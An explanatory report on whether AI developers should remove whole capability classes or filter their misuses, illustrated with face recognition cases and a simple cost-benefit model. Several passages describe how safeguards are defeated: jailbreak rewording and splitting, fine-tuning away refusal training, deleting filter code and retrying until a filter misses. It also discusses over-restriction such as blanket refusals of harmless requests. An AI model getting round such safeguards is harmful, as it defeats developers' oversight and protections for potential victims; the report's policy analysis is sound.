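# When AI developers should remove a whole capability instead of filtering its misuses

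## What it means to remove a capability class or to filter its misuses

Companies that build artificial intelligence (AI) systems limit what people can do with them, often to prevent harm. Sometimes a company removes a whole kind of ability, and sometimes it keeps the ability available and tries to stop only the people who would misuse it. Two services that handle photographs of faces show the difference.

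Anthropic's AI model Claude can describe a photograph but will not name the people in it. The rule appears in *Vision*, an Anthropic guide for software developers, which lists no exception for harmless requests, so someone labelling a grandparent's photo album gets the same refusal as a stalker.

A stalker can upload a photograph of someone's face to PimEyes, a face search engine founded in 2017, and the site returns other pictures of that face from around the web. It doesn't give a name, but Allyn reported in *'Too dangerous'* (2023) that finding one from the pictures takes little detective work. The company's rules allowed people to search only for themselves or for someone who had agreed, and its detection tools looked for stalkers and for people searching for children. Even so, Allyn found nothing that stopped a user from searching for anyone. Two years later, the terms of service "strictly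 prohibited" any search for another person, but Senator Blackburn's office wrote to ask the company about groups that used the site to publish the names and photographs of US federal officers.

### Basic terms

Anthropic's rule depends on the task, while PimEyes' depends on the user's purpose. A *capability class* is a kind of task that a system can do, such as identifying people from their faces, whatever the user's purpose. *Class removal* means making a whole capability class unavailable to some group of users, by any technical means. A *narrow filter* is a rule or a classifier (a program that sorts inputs into categories) that aims to block only the harmful uses of a capability class and leave the rest of the class available.

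Anderljung and Hazell (2023), in *Protecting Society from AI Misuse*, define misuse as "the intentional use of AI to achieve harmful outcomes", which leaves out accidents and incompetence. A police officer who arrests the wrong person because of a bad face match has done harm without misusing AI in this sense. Anderljung and Hazell concede that people will disagree about what counts as harmful, and they keep to cases that most people would condemn. *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), a draft US government guideline from the U.S. AI Safety Institute, treats the risk of misuse as a combination of how probable a harm is and how bad it would be.

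Knowledge or a tool is *dual use* if it serves both beneficial and harmful ends. Biology is the standard example. *Frontier Mitigations* (2025), from the industry body Frontier Model Forum, explains that data about pathogens helps a model assist with vaccine development but could also help somebody make a pathogen more dangerous. Developers face a choice between removal and filtering only because some capability classes are dual use. They would have no reason to restrict a class with only good uses, and they would simply remove one with only bad uses.

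### Where a restriction can act

A developer can intervene at several points between collecting the training data and dealing with a user who has already caused harm.

The earliest point at which a developer can act is before training, by using classifiers or keyword searches to remove data about, say, weapons development. OpenAI took violent and sexual images out of the training data for its image generator DALL-E 2, as Anderljung and Hazell recount. Leaving data out can remove a class, but it cannot filter misuses, because whatever the model doesn't learn is missing for every user, so an anatomy teacher loses the same pictures as a harasser. *Deep Ignorance* (2025), a study of filtered training data, found the method useful against knowledge related to biological threats. It also offers evidence that the method does little against general tendencies that don't depend on precise information,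 such as toxic language or a readiness to go along with harmful requests. Users can also put missing knowledge back by pasting it into a prompt or by *fine-tuning* the model, which means training the finished model further on new examples.

When a system is made of separate parts, its developer can release some and withhold others. The U.S. AI Safety Institute includes a similar measure among its examples, which is to limit access to particular model features that show high-risk capabilities. In 2022 Microsoft removed the classifiers for sensitive attributes from its face analysis service. New customers could not use the service to infer emotion, age and gender from a face, according to Engadget's *Microsoft will phase out facial recognition AI that could detect emotions*, but Microsoft kept the technology for "controlled" accessibility purposes. Withholding a component removes a capability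 class without filtering its uses. Such a removal always applies to a particular set of users, which in this case did not include Microsoft itself.

Alternatively, the developer can leave the ability in the model and have the product refuse requests to use it. Developers usually do this by training the model on examples where refusal is the right answer, then rewarding the responses that human raters or another AI system prefer. A cruder method is a system prompt, a hidden instruction that the developer places before each conversation. Clifford's *Preventing AI Misuse* cites research in which a line such as "ignore harmful requests" reduced harmful output. Refusal can block the whole capability or only its misuses. For example, a developer can train a model to turn down every request to identify a face, or only the requests that look like stalking. However, the model still has the ability,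 and refusal training can be undone or bypassed. The Frontier Model Forum reports that fine-tuning on a few dozen harmful examples is sometimes enough to undo it. Users also get past it with *jailbreaks*, which are prompts that reword a forbidden request, split it into steps or bury it in some other context.

Developers can also restrict who uses a capability. They might check customers against lists of known scammers, or set up *verified access*, which gives a restricted capability only to users whose identity or purpose the developer has checked. The Frontier Model Forum gives the example of medical researchers who get a model with fewer limits on discussing pathogens. Restricting users can also either filter misuse or remove a capability class, and it often does both at once. PimEyes blocks 27 countries, including Iran, China and Russia, for fear that their governments would use it to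 find protesters. The rule may work fairly well as a filter on governments, but it removes the whole class for an ordinary person in Iran who wants to check where their own face appears online.

Some classifiers judge single requests by examining the user's prompt, the model's answer or both. When a classifier flags a problem, the system can block the answer, end the session, send the case to a human reviewer or pass the request to a less capable model, which is called *fallback*. Narrow filters usually work this way, although a developer can set a classifier so broadly that it removes a whole class. A classifier can block a legitimate request, which is a *false positive*, or let a harmful one through, which is a *false negative*. Anderljung and Hazell give the example of an image generator with a filter that looks for suspect words. The filter might refuse a picture of a swimmer doing the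 "breast stroke", a false positive, but allow a request for a horse lying in a puddle of red liquid, a false negative that results in the gory image the developer wanted to prevent. Making a given filter stricter usually reduces false negatives but increases false positives. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) rates content filters as very effective at reducing misuse, but notes that they need extra computing power and that some attacks still defeat them.

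The last resort is to punish abuse after it has happened. A user whose requests keep setting off a filter may get a warning, then reduced access, then a ban, and in severe cases the developer can go to the police. Punishment can filter misuses but cannot remove a capability class, because someone has to use the capability before there is anything to punish. The developer has better information at this stage than at any earlier one, because it can look at a pattern of behaviour and at what the person did with the results. Punishment suits harms that come from repeat offenders, but it works poorly against biological weapons, where, as Clifford points out, a single case could be catastrophic.

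Most of these steps work only while the developer runs the model on its own computers. If the developer releases the model with *open weights*, publishing its parameters (the numbers that training produces), anyone can run and alter the model and remove the outer layers. In early versions of the image generator Stable Diffusion, users could switch off the safety filter by deleting a few lines of code. Clifford cites a study in which researchers undid the safety training of several of Meta's open Llama models for under $200. It is harder to restore knowledge that the model never learned or components that the developer never published, so the early steps matter more for open models than for hosted ones.

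### How much goes, and by what means

Published catalogues of safeguards tend to group them by where they are applied. The Frontier Model Forum distinguishes between limits on a model's knowledge, training in how it behaves, detection systems and access controls. The UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) uses the categories model-level, system-level, access and maintenance. These lists can help engineers decide what to build, but they don't show users how much of a subject is unavailable, because the type of safeguard doesn't determine how much it blocks.

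A request classifier can be built as a filter but, for users, effectively remove a whole capability class. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that the company deliberately launched its model Claude Fable 5 with a classifier that blocked almost all biology questions. For biologists, this amounted to class removal because the classifier blocked harmless questions along with dangerous ones.

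The means still matters because it affects how easily developers can loosen a restriction and how easily users can get around it. A developer can loosen a classifier in weeks, whereas a model that lacks the knowledge needs more training before it can answer. A clever prompt may get past a classifier but can't extract knowledge the model never learned, although a user may be able to supply that knowledge, as noted above.

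Breadth also depends on how the class is defined. Making images is one class, making sexual images is a smaller class within it, and removing the clothes from a photograph of a real person is smaller still. Anderljung and Hazell use DeepNude, an application that did the last of these, as their example of a capability that people should prefer not to exist. For a class that small and that harmful, removing the capability and filtering its misuses have almost the same effect, because even a perfect filter would block nearly everything. The choice is hard when valuable work and serious harm depend on the same task.

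### Removal for other reasons

Companies also remove features for reasons unrelated to misuse, such as when a feature doesn't work. OpenAI released a tool for detecting AI-written text in January 2023 and had withdrawn it by 20 July because of its "low rate of accuracy", according to a notice on OpenAI's *New AI classifier for indicating AI-written text* (2023). Anderljung and Hazell report that an OpenAI detector from that period recognised 26% of AI-written texts and wrongly flagged 9% of human-written texts.

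Developers also remove capabilities for financial reasons. In March 2026 OpenAI announced the end of Sora, its app for making short AI videos, and of the interface that let other companies' software use it. The company wanted to narrow its focus and save scarce computing power, according to Axios' *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app* (2026), and downloads had dropped 45% by January. OPB's *OpenAI pulls the plug on Sora* (2026) describes a growing number of complaints about deepfakes (realistic fake images or videos of real people) and other images made with Sora without the consent of the people in them. These complaints may have influenced the decision, but OpenAI's stated reasons don't support counting Sora as a removal to prevent misuse.

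IBM stopped selling general-purpose face recognition in June 2020. Its chief executive, Arvind Krishna, wrote that the company opposed the use of such technology for mass surveillance and racial profiling, according to Axios' *IBM is exiting the face recognition business* (2020). SiliconANGLE (2020), citing CNBC, reported that the business had brought in no significant revenue. The objection may still have been sincere, but a company gives up little when it drops a product that earns little, so IBM's decision is weak evidence that the harm outweighed the benefit.

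Natasha Crampton, writing for Microsoft, attributed the company's decision to cut emotion detection to the lack of scientific agreement on what emotions are, the difficulty of generalising across regions and populations, and "heightened privacy concerns", in remarks quoted by Biometric Update. The scientific and privacy objections are worth separating because a more accurate emotion detector would resolve the first but strengthen the second.

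### Four questions of fact

When misuse is the real reason for acting, the choice between removal and filtering depends on facts that vary by class. One is how much legitimate users gain from the class and how much of that benefit they would lose. Anderljung and Hazell hold that nearly every attempt to stop bad uses also hinders good ones, which they call the Misuse-Use Tradeoff. Face search, for example, could help blind people know who is in front of them, and it lets people check where their own pictures have ended up.

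Another factor is *harm concentration*, the extent to which a capability's harm comes from a small share of its uses or users, or falls on a small group of victims. If a few accounts do most of the damage, a developer can target those accounts. Giorgi Gobronidze, the head of PimEyes, told Allyn that the site's tools had intercepted only a few hundred cases of misuse, and took this as a sign that people worry too much. But that number includes only the cases the tools caught, so it might equally mean that the tools catch very little.

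The reliability of a filter depends largely on *separability*, which is how well anyone can tell harmful uses from useful ones with the information the developer has. For example, a woman looking for copies of her own picture and a man looking for his former partner both upload one photograph of a woman's face to a face-search site. No classifier can tell the two requests apart unless the site learns more about the person searching.

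Finally, substitutes matter because the harm that counts against offering a capability is the *marginal harm*, meaning harm that would not occur if this developer did not offer it. The U.S. AI Safety Institute warns that bad actors may already have tools that serve them better. According to Kashmir Hill, a reporter who has written a book on the subject, Google had built a face search engine by 2011 but held it back as too dangerous. By 2023, PimEyes, which had a staff of about 12, was offering one to the public, with a free basic version.

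## How to weigh lost benefit against prevented harm

A developer with good answers to all four questions still needs a way to combine them. Anderljung and Hazell recommend judging the Misuse-Use Tradeoff in a given case by estimating two ratios. One compares the harm of the misuses with the value of the uses, and the other measures how precisely a restriction targets the misuses.

### The Value Ratio and the Targetedness Ratio

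The *Value Ratio* is the total harm from a capability's misuses divided by the total benefit from its uses. It equals the number of misuses divided by the number of uses, multiplied by the average harm of a misuse divided by the average value of a use. In an invented example, people use a tool 1,000 times and gain $10 each time, and one misuse does $5,000 of damage. The Value Ratio is then 1/1,000 × 5,000/10, or 0.5. A ratio above 1 means the misuses do more harm than the uses do good.

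Both the lost benefit and the prevented harm include effects on people other than those who lose access. Anderljung and Hazell point out that society gets worse at finding flaws in the leading models if academics lose access to them. Stopping misuse can also make legitimate use more valuable. They cite an estimate that people would get 300 times as much spam if firms did not invest in blocking it, which would make email far less useful.

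The *Targetedness Ratio* is the product of two parts. The first is the chance that a restriction catches a misuse, divided by the chance that it wrongly catches a legitimate use. The second is the share of harm it removes from a caught misuse, divided by the share of value it removes from a caught legitimate use. Say a filter on the same tool catches 80% of misuses and 4% of legitimate uses, which makes the first part 20. A caught misuser gets nothing, but a caught legitimate user falls back to a weaker model and keeps half the value, so the second part is 2 and the ratio is 40. Multiplying this by the Value Ratio of 0.5 gives 20. The filter prevents $4,000 of expected harm and costs legitimate users $200, so it prevents $20 of harm for each dollar of benefit lost.

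The 2023 paper defines the Targetedness Ratio in two incompatible ways. In the text, the ratio is the percentage fall in the value of use divided by the percentage fall in harm, so a low number is good. The formula inverts the fraction, so a high number is good. For the filter above, the definition in the text gives 2%/80%, or 0.025, instead of 40, and multiplying 0.025 by the Value Ratio gives a number with no useful meaning. Anderljung and Hazell almost certainly intended the formula, because they later describe restrictions that barely affect legitimate use as having a "high Targetedness Ratio".

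### Three conditions for restricting a capability

Anderljung and Hazell list estimating the tradeoff as a question for future research, but they give three conditions that a decision-maker can judge without numbers. One is that measures at later stages don't work well enough. They generally prefer to limit the damage from a misuse or punish it afterwards. Nuclear weapons are their exception. Defence is difficult and retaliation is dangerous, so states try to control who gets them at all.

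Another condition is that the harm is large. If it exceeds the benefit, a restriction that removes all of the system's value is "a blessing, not a curse". If the harm is severe but the benefit is larger still, Anderljung and Hazell argue that the developer should spend more on building a precise restriction. The last condition is that the restriction hardly affects legitimate use. For example, an invisible watermark in generated images helps other companies detect fakes and makes almost no difference to honest users.

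A capability need not meet every condition. Anderljung and Hazell write in their plain-language summary, *Preventing Harms From AI Misuse*, that restrictions are most justified when "some or all" of them hold. The 2025 journal version, with Moritz von Knebel as a third author, keeps all three conditions in its abstract. It now describes restrictions as warranted "in some circumstances" and adds DNA order screening as an example of a control outside AI.

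These conditions apply to both filters and removals, and they can conflict. Harm that exceeds the benefit supports removal, while a precise way to intervene supports a filter. Sometimes neither option is attractive, as with *spear phishing*, in which a fraudster writes a message tailored to one victim. The text can look just like an ordinary marketing email, so a filter would block a lot of useful writing, and removing the capability would stop the model from writing persuasive emails for anyone. Anderljung and Hazell suggest that better screening of incoming mail may do more good, since it works whether or not a machine wrote the message.

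### Comparing release, filtering and removal

The product of the two ratios shows whether a restriction is better than no restriction, but it is a poor guide to choosing between a filter and removal. Removal stops all misuse and all legitimate use, so its Targetedness Ratio is 1. Any filter that does better than chance scores higher, even if the harm it lets through exceeds the benefit to legitimate users. A developer therefore has to compare the total harm and benefit under each option. The calculation below is original to this report and uses invented numbers.

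Let B be the benefit of releasing a capability without restrictions, and H the marginal harm of doing so, in the same unit. A filter blocks a share a of the benefit and misses a share m of the harm. The three options are then worth:

- unrestricted release: B − H
- filtering: (1 − a)B − mH
- removal: 0, since both the benefit and the marginal harm disappear

Removal beats filtering when the harm that remains after filtering, mH, exceeds the benefit that remains, (1 − a)B, which is equivalent to H/B > (1 − a)/m. Filtering beats unrestricted release when the harm it prevents, (1 − m)H, exceeds the benefit it blocks, aB, which is equivalent to H/B > a/(1 − m).

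If a filter blocks 10% of the benefit (B) and misses 5% of the harm (H), removal is better only when H is more than 18 times B, because 0.90/0.05 is 18. Unrestricted release is better only when H is less than about 0.105 times B. Between those thresholds, the filter is the best option. If the filter misses half the harm instead, the threshold for removal falls to 1.8 times B. The table shows the value of each option as H grows, with B set at 100.

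| Harm (H) | Unrestricted release | Filter that misses 5% | Filter that misses 50% | Removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 95 | 89.75 | 87.5 | 0 |
| 50 | 50 | 87.5 | 65 | 0 |
| 500 | −400 | 65 | −160 | 0 |
| 2,500 | −2,400 | −35 | −1,160 | 0 |

When the harm is 500, five times the benefit, the choice between removing the capability and filtering its misuses depends on the quality of the filter. Someone who knew only this ratio might remove the capability and lose 65 units of value.

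The values a and m are shares of benefit and harm, not of requests. A filter that wrongly blocks 2% of requests could eliminate far more than 2% of the benefit if those requests come from the researchers who gain most from the tool. Similarly, a filter that misses few harmful requests can miss most of the harm if those requests come from the most dangerous users. Filtering is worth considering only if a and m add up to less than 1. At exactly 1, the two thresholds meet and the filter is never the best option.

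Doctors face a similar choice among leaving a possibly ill patient alone, testing first, and treating without testing. *Determining the Optimal Sequence of Multiple Tests* (Böttcher and Felder, 2025) restates the thresholds that Pauker and Kassirer worked out for this choice in 1975 and 1980. If treating everyone stands for removal and testing stands for filtering, the paper's equations for a free and harmless test reduce to the two thresholds above. An expensive or risky test is worth doing in fewer cases, and a filter that needs computing power and human reviewers is likewise worth using in fewer cases. If running the filter that misses 5% costs as much as 5% of B, the range in which filtering is the best option shrinks from 0.105–18 to about 0.16–17.

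In practice, doctors' thresholds are far from the calculated ones. *The therapeutic threshold in clinical decision-making for TB* (De Rooij, Lynen and colleagues, 2023) reviewed the research on when to treat suspected tuberculosis without further testing. Calculations put the threshold at a 2–3% probability of disease, but most physicians said they would not treat below 20–50%. One possible reason is that doctors mind the harm they cause by treating more than the harm they allow by doing nothing. An AI developer with the same instinct would probably restrict too much, because it would feel responsible for crimes committed with its product but would not notice the discoveries that researchers never made because they were blocked.

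### When misuse would move to other tools

Since H includes only marginal harm, the availability of substitutes can change whether removal is right. If the misuse of a capability does 30 times as much harm as its legitimate use does good, removal is right even when the filter misses only 5% of misuse, because 30 is above the threshold of 18. But if 90% of the misuse would move to other tools and do the same damage there, removal would prevent only a tenth of the harm. H would then be 3 times B, well below the threshold, and the filter would be the better choice. For removal to be right in that case, the total misuse would have to do more than 180 times as much harm as the legitimate use does good.

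Removal is still right, even after accounting for displacement, if the filter misses half the harm, because the harm it lets through (3) exceeds the benefit it preserves (1.8). When misuse is less harmful, displacement can make even a good filter not worth using. If misuse does half as much harm as the use does good, the filter that misses 5% would normally be justified. But if 90% of that misuse would happen anyway, H is only 0.05 times B, and unrestricted release is better.

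Developers should apply the same discount to B, because legitimate users can switch tools too. If they could also get 90% of their benefit elsewhere, the ratio returns to 30 and removal is right again. The decision therefore depends on whether misusers switch more readily than legitimate users, which varies by capability.

Substitutes probably affect m as well. Someone who would give up rather than look for another tool will often also give up when a filter refuses. If most of the marginal harm comes from people like this, a filter will stop more of it than tests against determined attackers suggest.

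### When the harm is rare and nobody can estimate it

All of this assumes that H can be estimated, which is difficult but possible for common crimes. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) estimates it for cyberattacks. For each type of attack, the paper multiplies the number of attempts in a year by the chance of success and the damage per success, then subtracts the same product for a world in which attackers have no help from AI. It starts from an estimate of $500 billion a year in existing damage, with a 90% range of $100 billion to $1 trillion. Its evidence on the chance of success includes a simulated 32-step attack on a company network. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed the attack in 6 of 10 tries, and no model from before 2026 had completed it.

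Many of the other inputs are guesses made in the paper as illustrations. Under those guesses, a developer that wanted to keep the added harm below $1 billion a year would have to cut effective exposure to about 1.5% of its level under public access, so m could be no higher than about 0.015. For biological weapons, Anterola and colleagues found the evidence too thin to support any number.

With biological weapons, nearly all of H may come from a single event that has never happened. Suppose a capability brings $100 million of benefit a year and adds a small chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion. If the added chance is one in a million per year, H is $1 million and the capability needs no restriction. At one in 10,000, H equals B and the filter that misses 5% is best. At one in 100, H is $10 billion and the developer should remove the capability. Reasonable experts could disagree across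 that whole range, and experiments may not show who is right. The U.S. AI Safety Institute notes that realistically imitating an attacker can be too dangerous or unethical to attempt, and that alarming results on a simple test may not hold up under realistic conditions.

One reply is that the developer needs only a rough idea of which side of each threshold H falls on. With the filter that misses 5%, filtering is the better choice across a range of H whose highest value is 171 times its lowest. An estimate near the middle of that range could be wrong by a factor of ten in either direction without changing the decision. With the filter that misses half, the highest value is only nine times the lowest, so the developer has to know H much more accurately. The reply is less convincing for catastrophes, because someone able to build a weapon may also be unusually good at beating a filter, so m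 could be large even if the filter rarely fails.

Another response is to set a limit on risk instead of weighing benefits against harms. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), Google DeepMind aims to justify a model's release by showing that the risk of misuse is "tolerably low". *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) describes the explicit limits used in older industries. In US aviation, a failure that would prevent safe flight and landing should happen no more than once in a billion flight hours. The UK nuclear industry treats a member of the public's risk of death as unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year and broadly acceptable below 1 in a million. Many industries also weigh costs and benefits in a middle zone, where operators must keep reducing the risk until the cost of going further is "grossly disproportionate" to the gain.

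Applying a limit on risk requires an estimate of the risk, just as weighing benefit against harm does. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* calls such limits ideal but immature for AI, and recommends tying safety measures mainly to what a model can do, which is easier to test. GovAI, a research centre, advised the US government that developers should not decide whether to release a model by comparing risk estimates with risk limits.

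If neither method yields a reliable number, a developer can still compare the two possible mistakes. Removing a harmless capability for six months loses six months of benefit, and the developer can then restore it. Keeping a capability that helps someone start a pandemic does harm that nobody can reverse. This is a good argument for removing a capability while the developer builds and tests a filter. But it would justify removing almost any capability if every imaginable disaster counted, so it requires a specific route from the capability to the disaster and some evidence that the model would help a person follow it.

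### People who never agreed to the risk

Adding up benefit and harm also implies that one person's gain can cancel another person's loss. Suppose a million people each get $10 worth of enjoyment from an image generator, and a few users make fake pictures that do $50,000 of harm to each of 100 victims. The total benefit is $10 million and the total harm is $5 million, so by this calculation even unrestricted release is better than removal. But the victims never agreed to be harmed, and the benefit goes to other people.

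*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* notes that a rule for accepting risk may reflect an ethical view that people rarely state. Limits on the probability and severity of harm are based mostly on overall welfare, while other rules are based on fairness, human rights, or whether the people affected have consented.

A developer can keep the same arithmetic but give more weight to harm that falls on people who had no say. This has some precedent, since US oil and gas facilities must meet stricter risk limits for vulnerable groups in places such as schools, hospitals and prisons. If harm to the victims counts ten times as much, then with the filter that misses 5%, the threshold for removal drops from 18 to 1.8 in unweighted terms. In the image example, a weight of ten makes H five times B, so unrestricted release becomes the worst option and that filter the best. However, someone has to choose the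 weight, and people who believe that rights can't be traded for benefits will reject any weight.

Rights can also constrain the decision. *Technology, liberty, and guardrails* (Mills, 2024) starts from users' freedom and argues that developers should restrict a technology only to prevent accidental misuse or as a proportionate way to stop people from violating others' rights. On this view, users' enjoyment presumably cannot justify violating somebody's rights. But the restriction has to be proportionate, and removal is hard to call proportionate if a filter would protect the victims equally well. Judging this requires estimating m, to see how many victims the filter leaves exposed, and a, to see how many innocent users it affects.

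When the harm is grave and the benefit to each user is trivial, it makes more sense to compare what a typical victim suffers with what a typical blocked user loses than to add up all the harms and benefits. The comparison is easy if a victim's reputation is ruined and a blocked user loses $10 of fun, but much harder if the victim is harassed and a patient is left waiting for a drug. Refusing to accept any victims of misuse that a filter misses would be too strict, because the same rule would ban cameras and telephones. It would also overlook third parties who benefit from a capability, such as patients who would have gained from research that its removal prevents.

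### Filters, users and attackers change

The values of a and m will change after release because attackers can keep trying. If a filter misses 5% of harmful requests and each attempt is independent, someone who tries 20 times has a 64% chance of getting through at least once. If every attacker is that persistent, m rises from 0.05 to 0.64, and the threshold for removal drops from 18 to about 1.4. Developers can counter this by monitoring whole accounts instead of single requests. Anderljung and Hazell also advise developers to keep the details of detection private, because attackers who know how it works can evade it more easily.

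Legitimate users also adapt to the filter. Some learn to phrase their questions so that they pass, which lowers a. Others stop using the tool after a few refusals. The requests they would have made never appear in the developer's records, so the measured false positive rate understates the benefit lost to the filter.

A developer can use the thresholds to work out how much harm a filter can miss before removal becomes the better choice. The limit is the value of m at which mH equals (1 − a)B. If a capability's harm is five times its benefit and a is 0.10, the limit is 0.18. The developer could record this limit before release, keep testing the filter against new attacks, and withdraw the capability if the share of missed harm rises above it.

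Better information about each request can lower a and m at the same time. *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that refusing requests by topic is not enough in cybersecurity, where the same help can serve an attacker or a defender. It proposes judging each request on several dimensions relevant to the balance between offence and defence, and lets developers set their own tolerance for risk.

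H changes as well. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Toner describes the gap between the most advanced models and those that anyone can get as an "adaptation buffer", a limited period in which society can prepare for what bad actors will soon be able to do. If hospitals, software companies or governments use that time to strengthen their defences, each later misuse does less damage, and a removal that was right at first may no longer be justified. A developer that publishes a model's weights cannot remove a capability later, because it cannot recall the copies people have already made. Before publishing, it should therefore use the value of m that it expects once users have stripped out the safeguards.

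## Who loses when a capability goes: face recognition

The benefit B in those comparisons is a single sum, which doesn't show who receives it. When companies cut back face recognition, most users lost a convenience, but blind users lost information that sighted people get by looking. Their complaints helped change what one developer planned to offer.

### Detecting, describing, inferring and identifying

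People use "face recognition" for several tasks. *Detection* is finding a face in a picture and marking its position, as a phone camera does before it focuses. *Description* is reporting what anyone could see in the picture, such as grey hair or a beard. *Inference* is guessing something the picture doesn't show for certain, such as mood or age. *Identification* is naming the person.

Face recognition software identifies someone by turning their face into a string of numbers, called a *template* or *faceprint*, and looking for a close match among stored templates. It can name only people whose templates are stored. A related task, *verification*, compares a face with a single template to check that someone is who they claim to be. Fortune reported in 2022 that Uber used Microsoft's service in this way to confirm that the person driving matched the account on file.

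Greater accuracy would reduce the harm from inference, which mostly hurts people when it is wrong, for example if software reads a nervous job applicant as hostile, but identification can hurt people most when it is right. Understanding AI's *We need to talk about facial recognition* gives the hypothetical example of a young woman in a bar who declines to give a man her number. With a face search app, he could photograph her, learn who she is and turn up at her home or workplace the next day, and a more accurate app would increase that danger.

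### Where Microsoft drew the edge

In June 2022 Microsoft set different rules for detecting faces, recognizing them and classifying their attributes. It left detection open to every customer, along with related measurements such as the angle of the head and whether the person wore glasses. Customers who wanted recognition, including a service that names celebrities, had to apply and say what they wanted it for. Microsoft retired its classifiers for emotion, gender, age, smiles, hair, facial hair and makeup, and gave existing customers until 30 June 2023 to stop using them.

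Microsoft was inconsistent in one case about what it removed. It retired the classifier for beards but kept the one for glasses, although beards are just as visible. It listed hair and makeup among "identity attributes", possibly because they are clues to gender, and so removed some plain description along with the guesswork.

Microsoft removed age estimation but kept identification, even though identification is the task a stalker wants. It doubted the science behind emotion detection, and a reviewer has less basis for approving a use when nobody is sure the tool measures what it is supposed to measure. Microsoft also argued that open access to trait classifiers invited stereotyping, discrimination and unfair denial of services. Recognition had customers with a definite purpose that a reviewer could examine, such as Uber, which used it to check its drivers.

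The accessibility exception is hard to reconcile with that doubt. Microsoft kept the retired classifiers for Seeing AI, its app for people with visual impairments, and a classifier that misreads faces will misread them there too. The exception makes more sense as a judgement about consequences. If Seeing AI wrongly tells a blind man that his friend is smiling, he will probably realise the mistake as they talk. If an employer uses the same classifier in job interviews, as Fortune says companies had already done with such technology, a rejected applicant may never learn why. Microsoft could keep one use and drop the other because it built the app itself, whereas customers of the general service could build whatever they liked.

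In 2020, IBM gave up general-purpose face recognition altogether, while Amazon and Microsoft kept their systems but announced that they would stop letting police use them. Fortune describes the pledge as lasting until federal regulation exists. Amazon first set its pause at one year, then in 2021 extended it until further notice. In September 2023, Understanding AI still found few if any federal restrictions.

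The police probably lost little from the withdrawal. They could use Clearview AI, a face search engine that has helped officers identify child molesters and bank robbers. The company says its database has 30 billion images. Departments across the US also use Rank One Computing's algorithms inside other vendors' products, according to WIRED's *Meta Tapped a Pentagon Supplier to Prototype Face Recognition for Its Glasses*. Because the alternatives were so good, the withdrawal probably also did little to protect anyone from police surveillance.

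### What went when Facebook deleted a billion templates

Facebook's shutdown of face recognition in November 2021 affected far more people. In *An Update On Our Use of Face Recognition*, Pesenti, Meta's vice-president for AI, wrote that more than a third of Facebook's daily users had opted in and that the company would delete more than a billion face templates.

When Meta removed face recognition from Facebook, users lost suggestions of whom to tag in a photo and alerts when they appeared in pictures other people posted. Automatic alt text, which describes images for blind and visually impaired users, also stopped naming the people in them. Meta kept narrower uses, such as helping people back into a locked account, verifying their identity for financial products and unlocking a personal device.

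Sighted users could still recognise their friends and tag them by hand, but blind users would hear how many people were in a photo and no longer who they were, unless someone had added the names. Pesenti conceded that telling a blind person that the face in their feed belongs to a school friend was "a valuable feature", and described losing it as a difficult tradeoff.

The alt text had named people in about 4% of photos, so the loss was small for Facebook as a whole. But that figure covers all photos, presumably including many with no people in them, so the share must have been higher among pictures of people. It also doesn't measure how much each picture mattered to the user. Someone who follows their family on Facebook may care more about the four photos in a hundred with a familiar name than about the other 96.

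The opt-in figure is also limited evidence of how much users valued face recognition. Agreeing to a setting takes almost no effort, and this one covered several features, so a third of daily users could have opted in without valuing any of them much. The figure is better evidence of consent. Facebook matched faces against people who had opted in, which weakens the objection that the people identified had never agreed to it.

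WIRED's *Meta Silently Added Face-Recognition Code for Its Smart Glasses* recounts that Meta paid $650 million to settle a class action by Illinois users over photo tagging, and in 2024 agreed to pay Texas $1.4 billion over allegations that it had collected biometric data unlawfully. Pesenti attributed the shutdown to "growing societal concerns" and the lack of clear rules, but gave no count of people harmed. The case is therefore useful for understanding what people lose when a capability is removed, but provides very little evidence about whether the harm justified the removal.

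### Be My AI and the blurred faces

Blind users were more involved in the next case. Be My Eyes, which makes tools for people with visual impairments, began working with OpenAI in March 2023 on an app called Be My AI. A blind person took a photograph with a phone, and GPT-4V, the version of GPT-4 that accepts images, described it. OpenAI's *GPT-4V(ision) System Card* (2023) reports that the pilot started with nearly 200 testers. By September it had 16,000, who requested 25,000 descriptions a day, and Be My Eyes had 500,000 blind and low-vision users in all.

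During the trial, OpenAI began to hide faces from the model. The app could still describe a room, but it blurred people's faces and stopped describing them, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI doesn't want GPT-4 to be used for facial recognition*, which drew on a New York Times report. OpenAI was worried because GPT-4 could recognise prominent people and might put the wrong name to a face or assign someone the wrong gender or emotional state. It was also concerned about privacy law and the risk of bias.

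The testers objected. They wanted to know what people looked like, both in person and in social media posts, and to check their own appearance. One thanked the developers for descriptions of family members, including some "who have passed on". Be My Eyes' *Image to Text AI and Blurred Faces* (18 September 2023) called the lack of facial description "frustrating and disappointing". It said that identifying people raised complicated legal questions that would take longer to resolve, and asked only for "basic facial and human descriptions". It also warned that some photographs with people in them might fail to process at all while the two organisations looked for a fix.

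A week later OpenAI described a similar plan. It was designing safeguards that would let Be My AI describe faces and people without naming anyone, and it hoped "someday" to find a way for blind people to identify others as well. For the general public, it had trained the model to refuse to identify people. In internal tests the model refused more than 98% of such requests, and its accuracy at naming people fell to 0%. The test pictures showed celebrities, members of Congress, and employees, who stood in for private individuals.

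That 98% measures how thoroughly OpenAI removed identification, not how well a narrow filter worked. OpenAI wasn't trying to tell a stalker's request from a daughter's, so the share of benefit lost (a in the earlier notation) was by design close to 1 for identification.

Blind users probably lost little when GPT-4 was stopped from identifying faces, given what it could do. The Decoder points out that the model recognised only people whose pictures appear many times on the internet. It could have told a blind user which politician was in a news photo, but it could not have recognised her sister. For the same reason it was a poor tool for a stalker, who would do better with PimEyes. Blurring faces was a greater loss because it took away descriptions of everybody, including her sister. The serious mistake was to treat description and identification as one capability, and OpenAI found this out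 because it had given the app to blind users, who would notice the loss.

### Counting a benefit

The Be My AI trial produced better evidence of face recognition's benefits than developers have for most capabilities they remove, but the evidence is still incomplete. A developer needs to know how many people use the capability, how much it is worth to each of them, and what they would do without it.

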